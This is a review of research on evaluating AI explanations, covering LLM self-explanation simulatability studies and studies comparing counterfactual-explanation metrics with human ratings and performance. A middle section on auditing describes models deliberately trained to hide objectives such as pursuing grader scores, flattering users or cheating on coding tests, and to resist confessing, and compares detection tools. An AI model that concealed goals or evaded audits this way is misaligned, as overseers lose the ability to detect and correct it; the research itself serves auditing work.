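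On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model explained its answer before or after giving it made little difference. When Chen and colleagues had the models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the content of an explanation affects what people predict. But nobody made predictions without explanations. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 is usually right might also have done well, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

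Precision had almost no relationship with persuasiveness, which raters judged by factual correctness and coherence. Across four explanations of the same question, the correlation was 0.012, while the raters' judgements of persuasiveness correlated with each other at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make those explanations more informative about the model. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.012, because each explanation's precision was estimated from only about six usable follow-ups, but it would have to be much higher for persuasiveness to be a good substitute for precision.

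### Explanations of generated text

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) break an explanation into small units and check whether each one appears in the new output, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. If a model's explanation is that its summaries include the key event and any quotations, and its summary of another article has the event but no quotation, precision is 1/2. The test uses only articles that contain everything the explanation mentions.

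When people checked them, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 and a generality of about 0.5. For medical advice, precision was only 0.51 to 0.59 and generality 0.20 to 0.26. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain a skill, such as summarising, better than they explain their use of medical knowledge, where a small change in symptoms can change the advice.

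The summary results are hard to interpret without a baseline. The prompt required abstract explanations, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that it would appear without seeing an explanation. The medical scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly broke down only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% for news. When the model saw its original explanation while writing the new output, precision rose to 1.00. Limpijankit and colleagues take this to mean that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour and not the method, but a model that copied every item it was shown would also score 1.00, even if some items were wrongly extracted.

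### More confidence and little more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation, and tested both people and language models as predictors. It used the same kind of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues, with explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3. Predictors saw a question, the model's answer and an altered question. They then predicted the model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it.

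There were seven kinds of altered question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one kind freely. Each of the other four made one controlled change: denying an assumption behind the question, replacing a key term with a related one, changing a quantity word such as "all" to "some", or adding relevant facts.

Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 0.30 on average and that of a stronger one by about 0.15. The stronger judge already predicted better without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The explanations also made judges less likely to predict that the model would repeat its original answer. This effect was largest when the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question freely.

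For the human test, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers for 50 items, each with all seven kinds of altered question:

| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption denied | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
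| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. The human results therefore don't support Hong and Roth's claim that the explanations consistently improve accuracy for both judges and people. Average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If that pattern holds more widely, explanations could make people rely on a model more without helping them predict what it will do.

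The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations help people predict a model. One explanation mentioned programmes that give school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly applied the eligibility condition to a question about guaranteed lunches. Others didn't know what to predict when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

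The gap between people and language-model judges may partly come from the scoring. The judges could decline to predict if they thought the answer couldn't be inferred, whereas the volunteers had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 0.405 on questions with added facts, which is worse than random guessing, so the score probably counts a declined prediction as an error. Some of the judges' gain would then come from answering more often rather than more accurately.

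### The share of errors an explanation removes

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, makes the gain over a baseline into a measure of faithfulness. An absolute gain is hard to compare between models, because a predictor who is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points. Normalized simulatability gain therefore divides the improvement by the largest one possible:

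gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so they remove 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30, although it corrects three predictions in a hundred instead of nine. The gain is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct and negative if they lower accuracy.

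The altered inputs are real records from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Each differs from the original in at most two features, which keeps it realistic and lets the test cover combinations of features. Eighteen models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, explained their answers. Five language models, including some of those 18, made predictions for 7,000 pairs of inputs.

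Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5% and absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. They were most useful for diabetes diagnoses (42.8% on average) and least useful for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but when the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Randomness in the models' answers can also make a sound explanation look misleading, but it isn't the main cause of the errors. A predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, while predictors who read its explanations reached 35.6%.

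Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the replacement explanations still provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what the score measures is therefore information that any capable model could supply about how models tend to handle such a case.

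Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. They found no sign of self-knowledge, since each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. This doesn't contradict the small advantage found in explanations from models without such training, because training may have taught both models everything useful.

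Explanations by other models also helped when Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict three small models' answers to questions about a passage. The figures are gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Gain, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
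| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of the plain sentence template, so good prose doesn't make up for lost information. Llama-3's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for predictions of Llama-3. Some of this reasoning nearly leaks the answer. In one example, it included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when that office was founded. The judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

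### When language models can stand in for people

All the predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were language models, so its gains don't show how much a doctor or loan officer would learn. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also tested a substitute for human participants. It trained an algorithm to do their task and compared its accuracy with human results, including those of Hase and Bansal. It proposes using such algorithms to identify promising explanations, so they need to do relatively well with the explanations that people do well with, but they don't need to match people's accuracy.

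Language models are fairly good at judging what an explanation implies. On Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another (Cohen's kappas of 0.486 and 0.504, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 also matched human agreement when choosing the better of two replies, but this is weak evidence because people agreed so little with one another (0.265). Limpijankit and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 Turbo's kappa with people was 0.61 on news summaries, compared with 0.54 between people, and 0.65 on medical advice, compared with 0.74 between people.

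Predicting what another model will do is a different task, because the predictor can draw on its own knowledge. A language model may have learned the same facts and make the same mistakes as the model it is predicting, which would let it predict well without using the explanation. In Hong and Roth's human test, the language-model judge's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

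*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this shortcut. The study used language models to predict the outputs of classifiers that sort texts by occupation, sentiment, topic or emotion. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, however, predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. Even if they matched every correct output, they must have reproduced more than 40% of the classifier's errors to score that high, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

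Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. For the class "dentist", one method listed terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods scored 0.712 on the set of occupations that included dentists. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

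Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only names the class behind each label, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, adding a deliberately leaky explanation as a baseline, and using several language models as predictors. Of the four predictors they used, Llama-3.1-8B gave the opposite result to the other three.

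Language models can therefore reasonably stand in for people when checking what a text implies and filtering out explanations that help nobody. To estimate how much explanations help people, a researcher still needs people to complete at least a sample of the same items, under the same rules about guessing.

### Finding a planted fault

Auditing a model is harder than predicting its next output, because nobody tells the auditor which behaviour to look for. Researchers test this by training a fault into a model and asking investigators who don't know about it to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave human teams a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that grades its answers. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed,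 but not how much sparse autoencoders contributed, because the teams used them along with other techniques. Four teams are also too few to determine that contribution, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh as often as necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing. The agent questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right, which is generous, but the same rule applies with and without tools. These are the average success rates:

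| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making it write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
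| Steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools changed only how the agent prompted the model. Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. With five such tools, the agent's success rate on these models averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% without them. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points.

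Individual cases can make a method look more useful. With sparse autoencoders, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it used a helper and chose the first words of the model's reply. Comparing the autoencoders only with chat would not have shown that a simpler method worked better.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence and still not help. The agent ignored the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which misled the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger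 agent or an experienced person might have made better use of this evidence.

How a fault got into a model also affects how easily it can be detected. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models in seven ways to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it from the models' activations. Success varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, and harder still when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A tool's success on one planted fault is therefore weak evidence that it will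 find another.

### Faults nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that arose by itself, such as Gemma's misreading of `randomNum`. An AI agent read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Experiments had already determined whether it was. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points.

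Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders; activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two explained models and for agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but that didn't help either, so weak agents are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

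The tools changed the agents' predictions, but the effects of helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, without connecting the two. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because they produce activations that the prompt doesn't explain. If a model has been trained to have a secret word, the word shows up in its activations even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. With `randomNum`, the cause is a pair of parameter names visible in the prompt. The investigator needs to know what effect those names had, and a list of active concepts doesn't show that.

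In the test, agents could only read activations, because changing them or the prompt would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test therefore provides no evidence about tools that intervene. It also covers only behaviour that an edited prompt can explain. Auditors most need these tools when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because of an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the cases that prompt edits can check as a bad sign for the others.

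Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas to check with other experiments. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

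## Comparing automatic scores with people's ratings and performance

Researchers can compare counterfactual explanations by calculating scores such as closeness, by asking people to rate the explanations, or by measuring what people can do after reading them. Calculating scores is by far the cheapest, and most papers do only that. But researchers can use scores to find explanations that suit people only if explanations with better scores also get better ratings or help people more.

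### How rarely researchers test counterfactuals on people

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers, which included 100 distinct methods for generating counterfactuals. Only 36 of the papers (31%) contained a study with people. Twenty-five tested the method their paper proposed, and only seven compared it with another method. Many of the other studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which can't show whether one algorithm produces better counterfactuals than another. Keane and colleagues also criticise many of the studies for having too few participants, poor statistics or designs that can't be reproduced.

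As a result, researchers have mostly chosen their scores by intuition. For example, many methods try to change as few features as possible, but Keane and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one.

Explainability research as a whole has the same gap. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people. The keyword search probably missed some studies, and many of the papers may never have claimed to help people, so the problem is somewhat smaller than the 0.7% figure suggests.

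Some existing studies are very small. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, asked three people to rate counterfactual versions of ten news articles from 1 to 6. Average satisfaction was 5.13 for the new method and 2.67 and 2.93 for two older ones. The three raters agreed closely, so the preference is probably real for those ten articles. But ten articles and three raters are too few to generalize to other texts and readers. The paper acknowledges the small scale. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 personal contacts of the researchers ranked explanations for six scenes in a smart environment.

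### Seven automatic scores and five ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) directly compared automatic scores with people's ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which searches near typical examples of the target class, and selected 85 valid ones with a representative range of scores.

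Each of 167 online participants rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw the original and changed inputs in a table that highlighted the differences. They answered five questions on a four-point scale: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers were mostly correlated, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into an overall quality rating.

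They also calculated seven automatic scores for each counterfactual:

- the number of features it changes;
- the total size of the changes;
- the average distance to the five nearest training examples;
- diversity, which here means how unrelated the changed features are to one another in the data;
- an oracle score, which multiplies the explained model's probability for the target class by a second model's;
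- completeness, which is how much of the importance of the model's five most important features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes;
- the trust score.

Despite its name, the trust score has nothing to do with anybody's trust. It compares how far the counterfactual is from examples of two classes:

trust score = (average distance to the nearest examples of the closest other class) / (average distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class).

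Liedeker and colleagues used the three nearest examples of each class and measured distance as the total change across features. In the loan example, suppose the lender refused applicants with incomes and savings of (50, 10), (55, 11) and (60, 12), and approved (68, 16), (70, 14), (75, 12) and the heir with (50, 30). The counterfactual with an income of 70 and savings of 10 is on average 16 from the refused applicants and 6.3 from the three nearest approved ones, so its trust score is 2.5. The counterfactual with an income of 50 and savings of 28.2 is on average about 22 from both groups, so its trust score is 1.0. It is very close to the heir, but the other two nearest approved applicants are much further away.

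Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounts for just about 9% of the variation in quality (0.307²). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The direction of this correlation isn't entirely clear. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so low numbers were favourable. Liedeker and colleagues take positive correlations to mean that people prefer counterfactuals with higher scores, but they don't mention reversing the scale first. Understandability has the lowest published average of the five ratings, 1.87, which makes more sense if low numbers still mean approval. If the correlations were also calculated without reversing the scale, people slightly preferred counterfactuals with lower trust scores. Either way, the correlations are too small for any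 of the scores to replace people's ratings.

### Different patterns in different datasets

The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number of changes, their total size, the distance to the training data and diversity correlated with several of the ratings at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. None of the correlations for heart disease was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and more information for obesity. If they didn't reverse the scale, the preferences are the opposite, but diversity's correlations still have opposite signs in the two datasets.

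Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. The correlation between a given score and a given rating varied across datasets, with an average standard deviation of 0.31. With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, we would expect a standard deviation of about 0.2 even if the true correlation were the same in every dataset.

Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict ratings better in combination. Seven scores have 127 possible combinations, and for each they trained five kinds of model to predict the ratings of counterfactuals left out of the training data. They measured success by

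R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average rating).

A negative R² means that a model predicted worse than guessing the average would have. Linear models had an average R² of −1.25, so their squared error was on average 2.25 times that of guessing the average. Random forests did best, but their R² still averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, random forests beat guessing the average with 95 of the 127 combinations, and the best combination had an R² of 0.33. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 results on only 25 counterfactuals.

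Liedeker and colleagues see these failures as a sign of structural limits in the scores, but the evidence for that is weak because each model had only 20 to 24 counterfactuals to learn from. A linear model that uses all seven scores has to estimate eight numbers from that data, so it would probably predict badly even if the scores contained some useful information.

### What the weak correlations can and cannot rule out

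The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within a single dataset, or of about 0.3 across all 85 counterfactuals, so it could have missed weaker correlations. Liedeker and colleagues reply that correlations below 0.3 have little practical value. This is fair if the aim is to predict how people will rate one explanation.

Researchers usually use the scores to compare methods by their averages over many explanations. A score that gives little information about single explanations could still identify the method that people prefer on average. Liedeker and colleagues couldn't test this because all their counterfactuals came from one method. That method is also designed to make small, realistic changes, which probably reduced the variation in the scores and made any correlation harder to find.

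Noisy ratings weaken correlations too. Individual participants agreed little with one another, and even the averages were only modestly reliable. If a score has no measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings).

With a reliability of 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of 0.31 would imply a true one of 0.44.

A score can also accurately measure a property even if it correlates weakly with people's ratings. All 85 counterfactuals were valid, so each was a true statement about the model however people rated it. The study is a good reason to stop presenting closeness as a substitute for people's opinions, but researchers can still use closeness to measure the size of a change.

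### Weighting changes by personal effort

One reason a general score might predict preferences badly is that people differ in which changes they find difficult. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested this with imaginary credit applications that listed income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested.

In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers each considered 20 refused applications and chose between two ways to get approval. One option had the smaller total change, after dividing each feature's change by the feature's range. The other had the smaller change according to fixed weights the researchers had chosen to reflect effort. People chose the option with the smaller unweighted change 64% of the time, so the weighted measure predicted their choices only 36% of the time, less often than random guessing would. Participants also disagreed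 about how hard each change was. One thought a credit score was easier to change than income, employment or education, while another thought it was the hardest of all.

The 64% doesn't tell us how well closeness predicts preferences in general, because the pilot included only pairs on which the two measures disagreed.

In the main study, 41 people took part in two video interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between 25 pairs of options, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how difficult each person found each kind of change. These estimates served as personal weights. In the second, each person considered 15 new applications and chose between the option with the smaller unweighted change and the option with the smaller change under their own weights. Participants chose the latter 80.2% of the time on average. This is good evidence for personal weights,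 because the weights were estimated from choices made in a separate session.

The interviewers also made a preferred option gradually more demanding until the participant rejected it. One person wouldn't aim for a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought an income rise of more than 20% was unrealistic without a new job. Participants chose rounded and exact figures about equally often.

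The paper combines these findings in a model with two stages. It discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then chooses the remaining option with the smallest

Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ,

where wᵢ is how difficult the person finds changes to feature i. Suppose the ranges in our loan example are 100 for income and 50 for savings. Earning 20 more then counts as 0.20 and saving 18.2 more as 0.36, so income is the smaller change. If our applicant finds income three times as hard to change, the figures become 0.60 and 0.36, and the model predicts that they will choose to save. But if they would never try to save more than an extra 15, the model discards that option and predicts that they will choose to earn more.

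The paper reports that this model predicts choices with 84.4% accuracy, but that is only 27 correct predictions out of 32, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that they developed the model from the same interviews. They also calculated the accuracy only for pairs in which both options were within the person's limits, so it doesn't test the first stage. The 80.2% from the new applications is stronger evidence, although most participants came from a university's mailing lists or the researchers' contacts, and none had to carry out the changes.

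### Which qualities go with satisfaction

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined which other ratings predict satisfaction. They analysed answers from 196 people who had each rated 30 counterfactuals. In one, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. Besides satisfaction, participants rated feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. Trust here meant believing that the suggested change would bring about the promised outcome.

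On scales from 1 to 6, the fitted relationship was approximately

satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + smaller terms for the other four ratings.

The equation predicts satisfaction 0.36 points higher for each extra point of feasibility, if the other ratings are the same. The seven ratings together explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust explained 58%. A linear model also worked well on scenarios left out of its training data, with an average R² of 0.72.

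These results show how people's ratings correlate, not what causes satisfaction. The same person gave all eight ratings of an explanation, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the dataset, also suggests that people grade explanations as a whole. To find out whether feasibility increases satisfaction, researchers would need to vary an explanation's feasibility while keeping its other qualities the same.

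The importance of feasibility may help explain why automatic scores predict ratings so poorly. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that none of the seven scores they used measures actionability, and a calculation from the data can't easily show whether a particular person could get a degree. The importance of trust is more worrying, because raters couldn't check whether the change would reverse the model's decision. A method could therefore increase satisfaction by making invalid counterfactuals sound convincing.

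Domnich and colleagues also report that groups of participants with different rating patterns differed in medical background (p = 0.016) and machine learning experience (p = 0.030). They tested six background factors, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. It's plausible that doctors judge explanations differently from other people, but this study is only weak evidence for that.

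### Higher ratings without much better predictions

Ratings may also fail to show what people have learned. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured both ratings and learning. Their 127 participants learned to predict a simulated app's decisions about whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app uses a standard equation with five inputs: units of alcohol, weight, sex, how long the person has been drinking and whether they have eaten.

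In the training phase, participants made predictions for 40 people and saw the app's decision after each prediction. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group saw a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group saw only the decision. All three groups then made predictions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations, and answered questionnaires about how satisfied they were with the explanations and how much they trusted the app.

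Accuracy in this table is the average for both phases, and the last two columns are total questionnaire scores:

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, by 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers out of 40. It didn't predict significantly better than the causal group, but it reported much higher satisfaction and trust. The difference between the counterfactual and causal groups was about three-quarters of a standard deviation for satisfaction but only about a quarter for accuracy. Someone who looked only at the ratings would greatly overestimate how much more people learn from counterfactuals than from causal explanations.

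Counterfactuals came first on both ratings and performance, so Warren and colleagues go a little too far in calling this a dissociation between the two. The measures differed more clearly for causal explanations, which had lower average ratings than no explanation but slightly higher accuracy, although neither difference was significant. The app was also always right, so people could improve their predictions by learning about alcohol without learning anything specific to the app.

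*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four further experiments with a similar app and another app that judges whether chemicals are safe. In the first, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted the system's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. In the second experiment, people made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. The advantage of counterfactuals may therefore depend on the task. But the system was right in both experiments, so both tasks had the same correct answers, and the difference in results could be partly chance.

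Other studies found larger disagreements between people's ratings and their performance. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated app for insulin doses. People who saw rule-based explanations reported understanding the system better, but they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Domnich and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin (2021) with the reverse result, in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but didn't reliably increase their confidence or trust.

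### Feeding aliens

Ratings can also miss a difference in performance. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more from realistic counterfactuals than from the closest ones. In their game, players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good diet makes the pack grow and a bad one makes it shrink, but players don't know the rule. Growth depends on the amount of plant 2, which works only if the diet also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

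Players fed the aliens over 12 rounds. After every second round, they saw which diets would have produced better results in the last two. One group saw the closest diets that would have improved their results, while the other saw only such diets from the model's training data, which is how Kuhl and colleagues defined realism. The researchers recruited 100 players and analysed 74 after removing those who had rushed, failed attention checks or given repetitive answers.

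Players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than those who saw realistic ones, contrary to what Kuhl and colleagues had expected. The difference was significant in the last two rounds. In the survey afterwards, the two groups rated the feedback almost equally for helpfulness (3.70 for the closest and 3.64 for the realistic, on a five-point scale) and for how well they could use it (3.78 and 3.61).

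Pack size exaggerates small differences in skill because each round multiplies the previous total. A player who starts with 10 aliens and grows the pack by 50% a round has 577 after ten rounds, while one who grows it by 40% has 289. Players could also copy a suggested diet without understanding why it worked. When asked which plants mattered, the two groups did about equally well. Those who saw the closest counterfactuals classified an average of 2.85 of the five plants correctly, and the others 3.21. The closest counterfactuals therefore helped people play better, but there is no sign that they helped people understand the rule.

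The result may not apply to loans, because players didn't know what aliens normally eat and so couldn't benefit from a more realistic diet. A loan applicant knows roughly how much people on a given income save and might learn more from a realistic example. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals seemed more natural to players because they resembled the players' own choices.

### What a sound study needs

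Researchers need a control group that gets no explanation to tell whether an explanation helps people. Without one, they can only tell whether one explanation works better than another. Warren and colleagues included a control group. Kuhl and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison described here, but they report that, in a separate study using the same game, people given the closest counterfactuals did better than people given no explanation.

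Including a group that sees empty explanations is also useful. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) both compared actionable explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. The first found no significant difference in satisfaction and concluded that quality doesn't affect satisfaction as long as the explanation seems relevant. That conclusion is too strong, because a study can fail to detect a real difference. The second tested whether satisfaction in the two groups was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and couldn't establish that it was (p = 0.25). It concluded that the groups were not equally satisfied, but the test leaves that question open.

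The study also needs to measure what people do, such as predicting a decision, correcting a mistake or choosing a better diet. The measure should match the purpose of the explanation, since pack size and knowledge of the plants led to different conclusions about the same players. The best test uses new cases without explanations, as Warren and colleagues' did, so that copying doesn't count as learning. Ratings are still worth collecting because people may ignore an explanation they dislike and may trust a system too much if they like its explanations.

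The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference of D between two groups at the usual 5% level,

people per group ≈ 21 × (s / D)²,

where s is the standard deviation between people. In the study of the driving app, s was about 8 or 9 percentage points. Detecting the 4.6-point advantage over the control group would take about 64 people per group, but detecting the 2.2-point advantage over causal explanations would take more than 300. With 41 and 43 people in those groups, the study couldn't show that counterfactuals and causal explanations work equally well.

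A study also needs enough test items. Someone who has a 60% chance of predicting each decision correctly will usually score between 45% and 75% on ten items, but between 55% and 65% on 80. With more items, the result is also less likely to depend on a few unusual cases. Adding participants doesn't solve that problem, because a thousand people rating the same ten articles still provide evidence about only those ten.

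None of these studies fully compares all three kinds of measurement. Liedeker and colleagues had scores and ratings but didn't test what people could do, while Warren and colleagues had ratings and performance but didn't calculate scores for individual explanations. A study could combine all three by generating counterfactuals with several methods, scoring each counterfactual automatically, randomly assigning people to methods, and measuring both their ratings and their performance. This would show whether people also prefer and learn most from the methods with the best scores.

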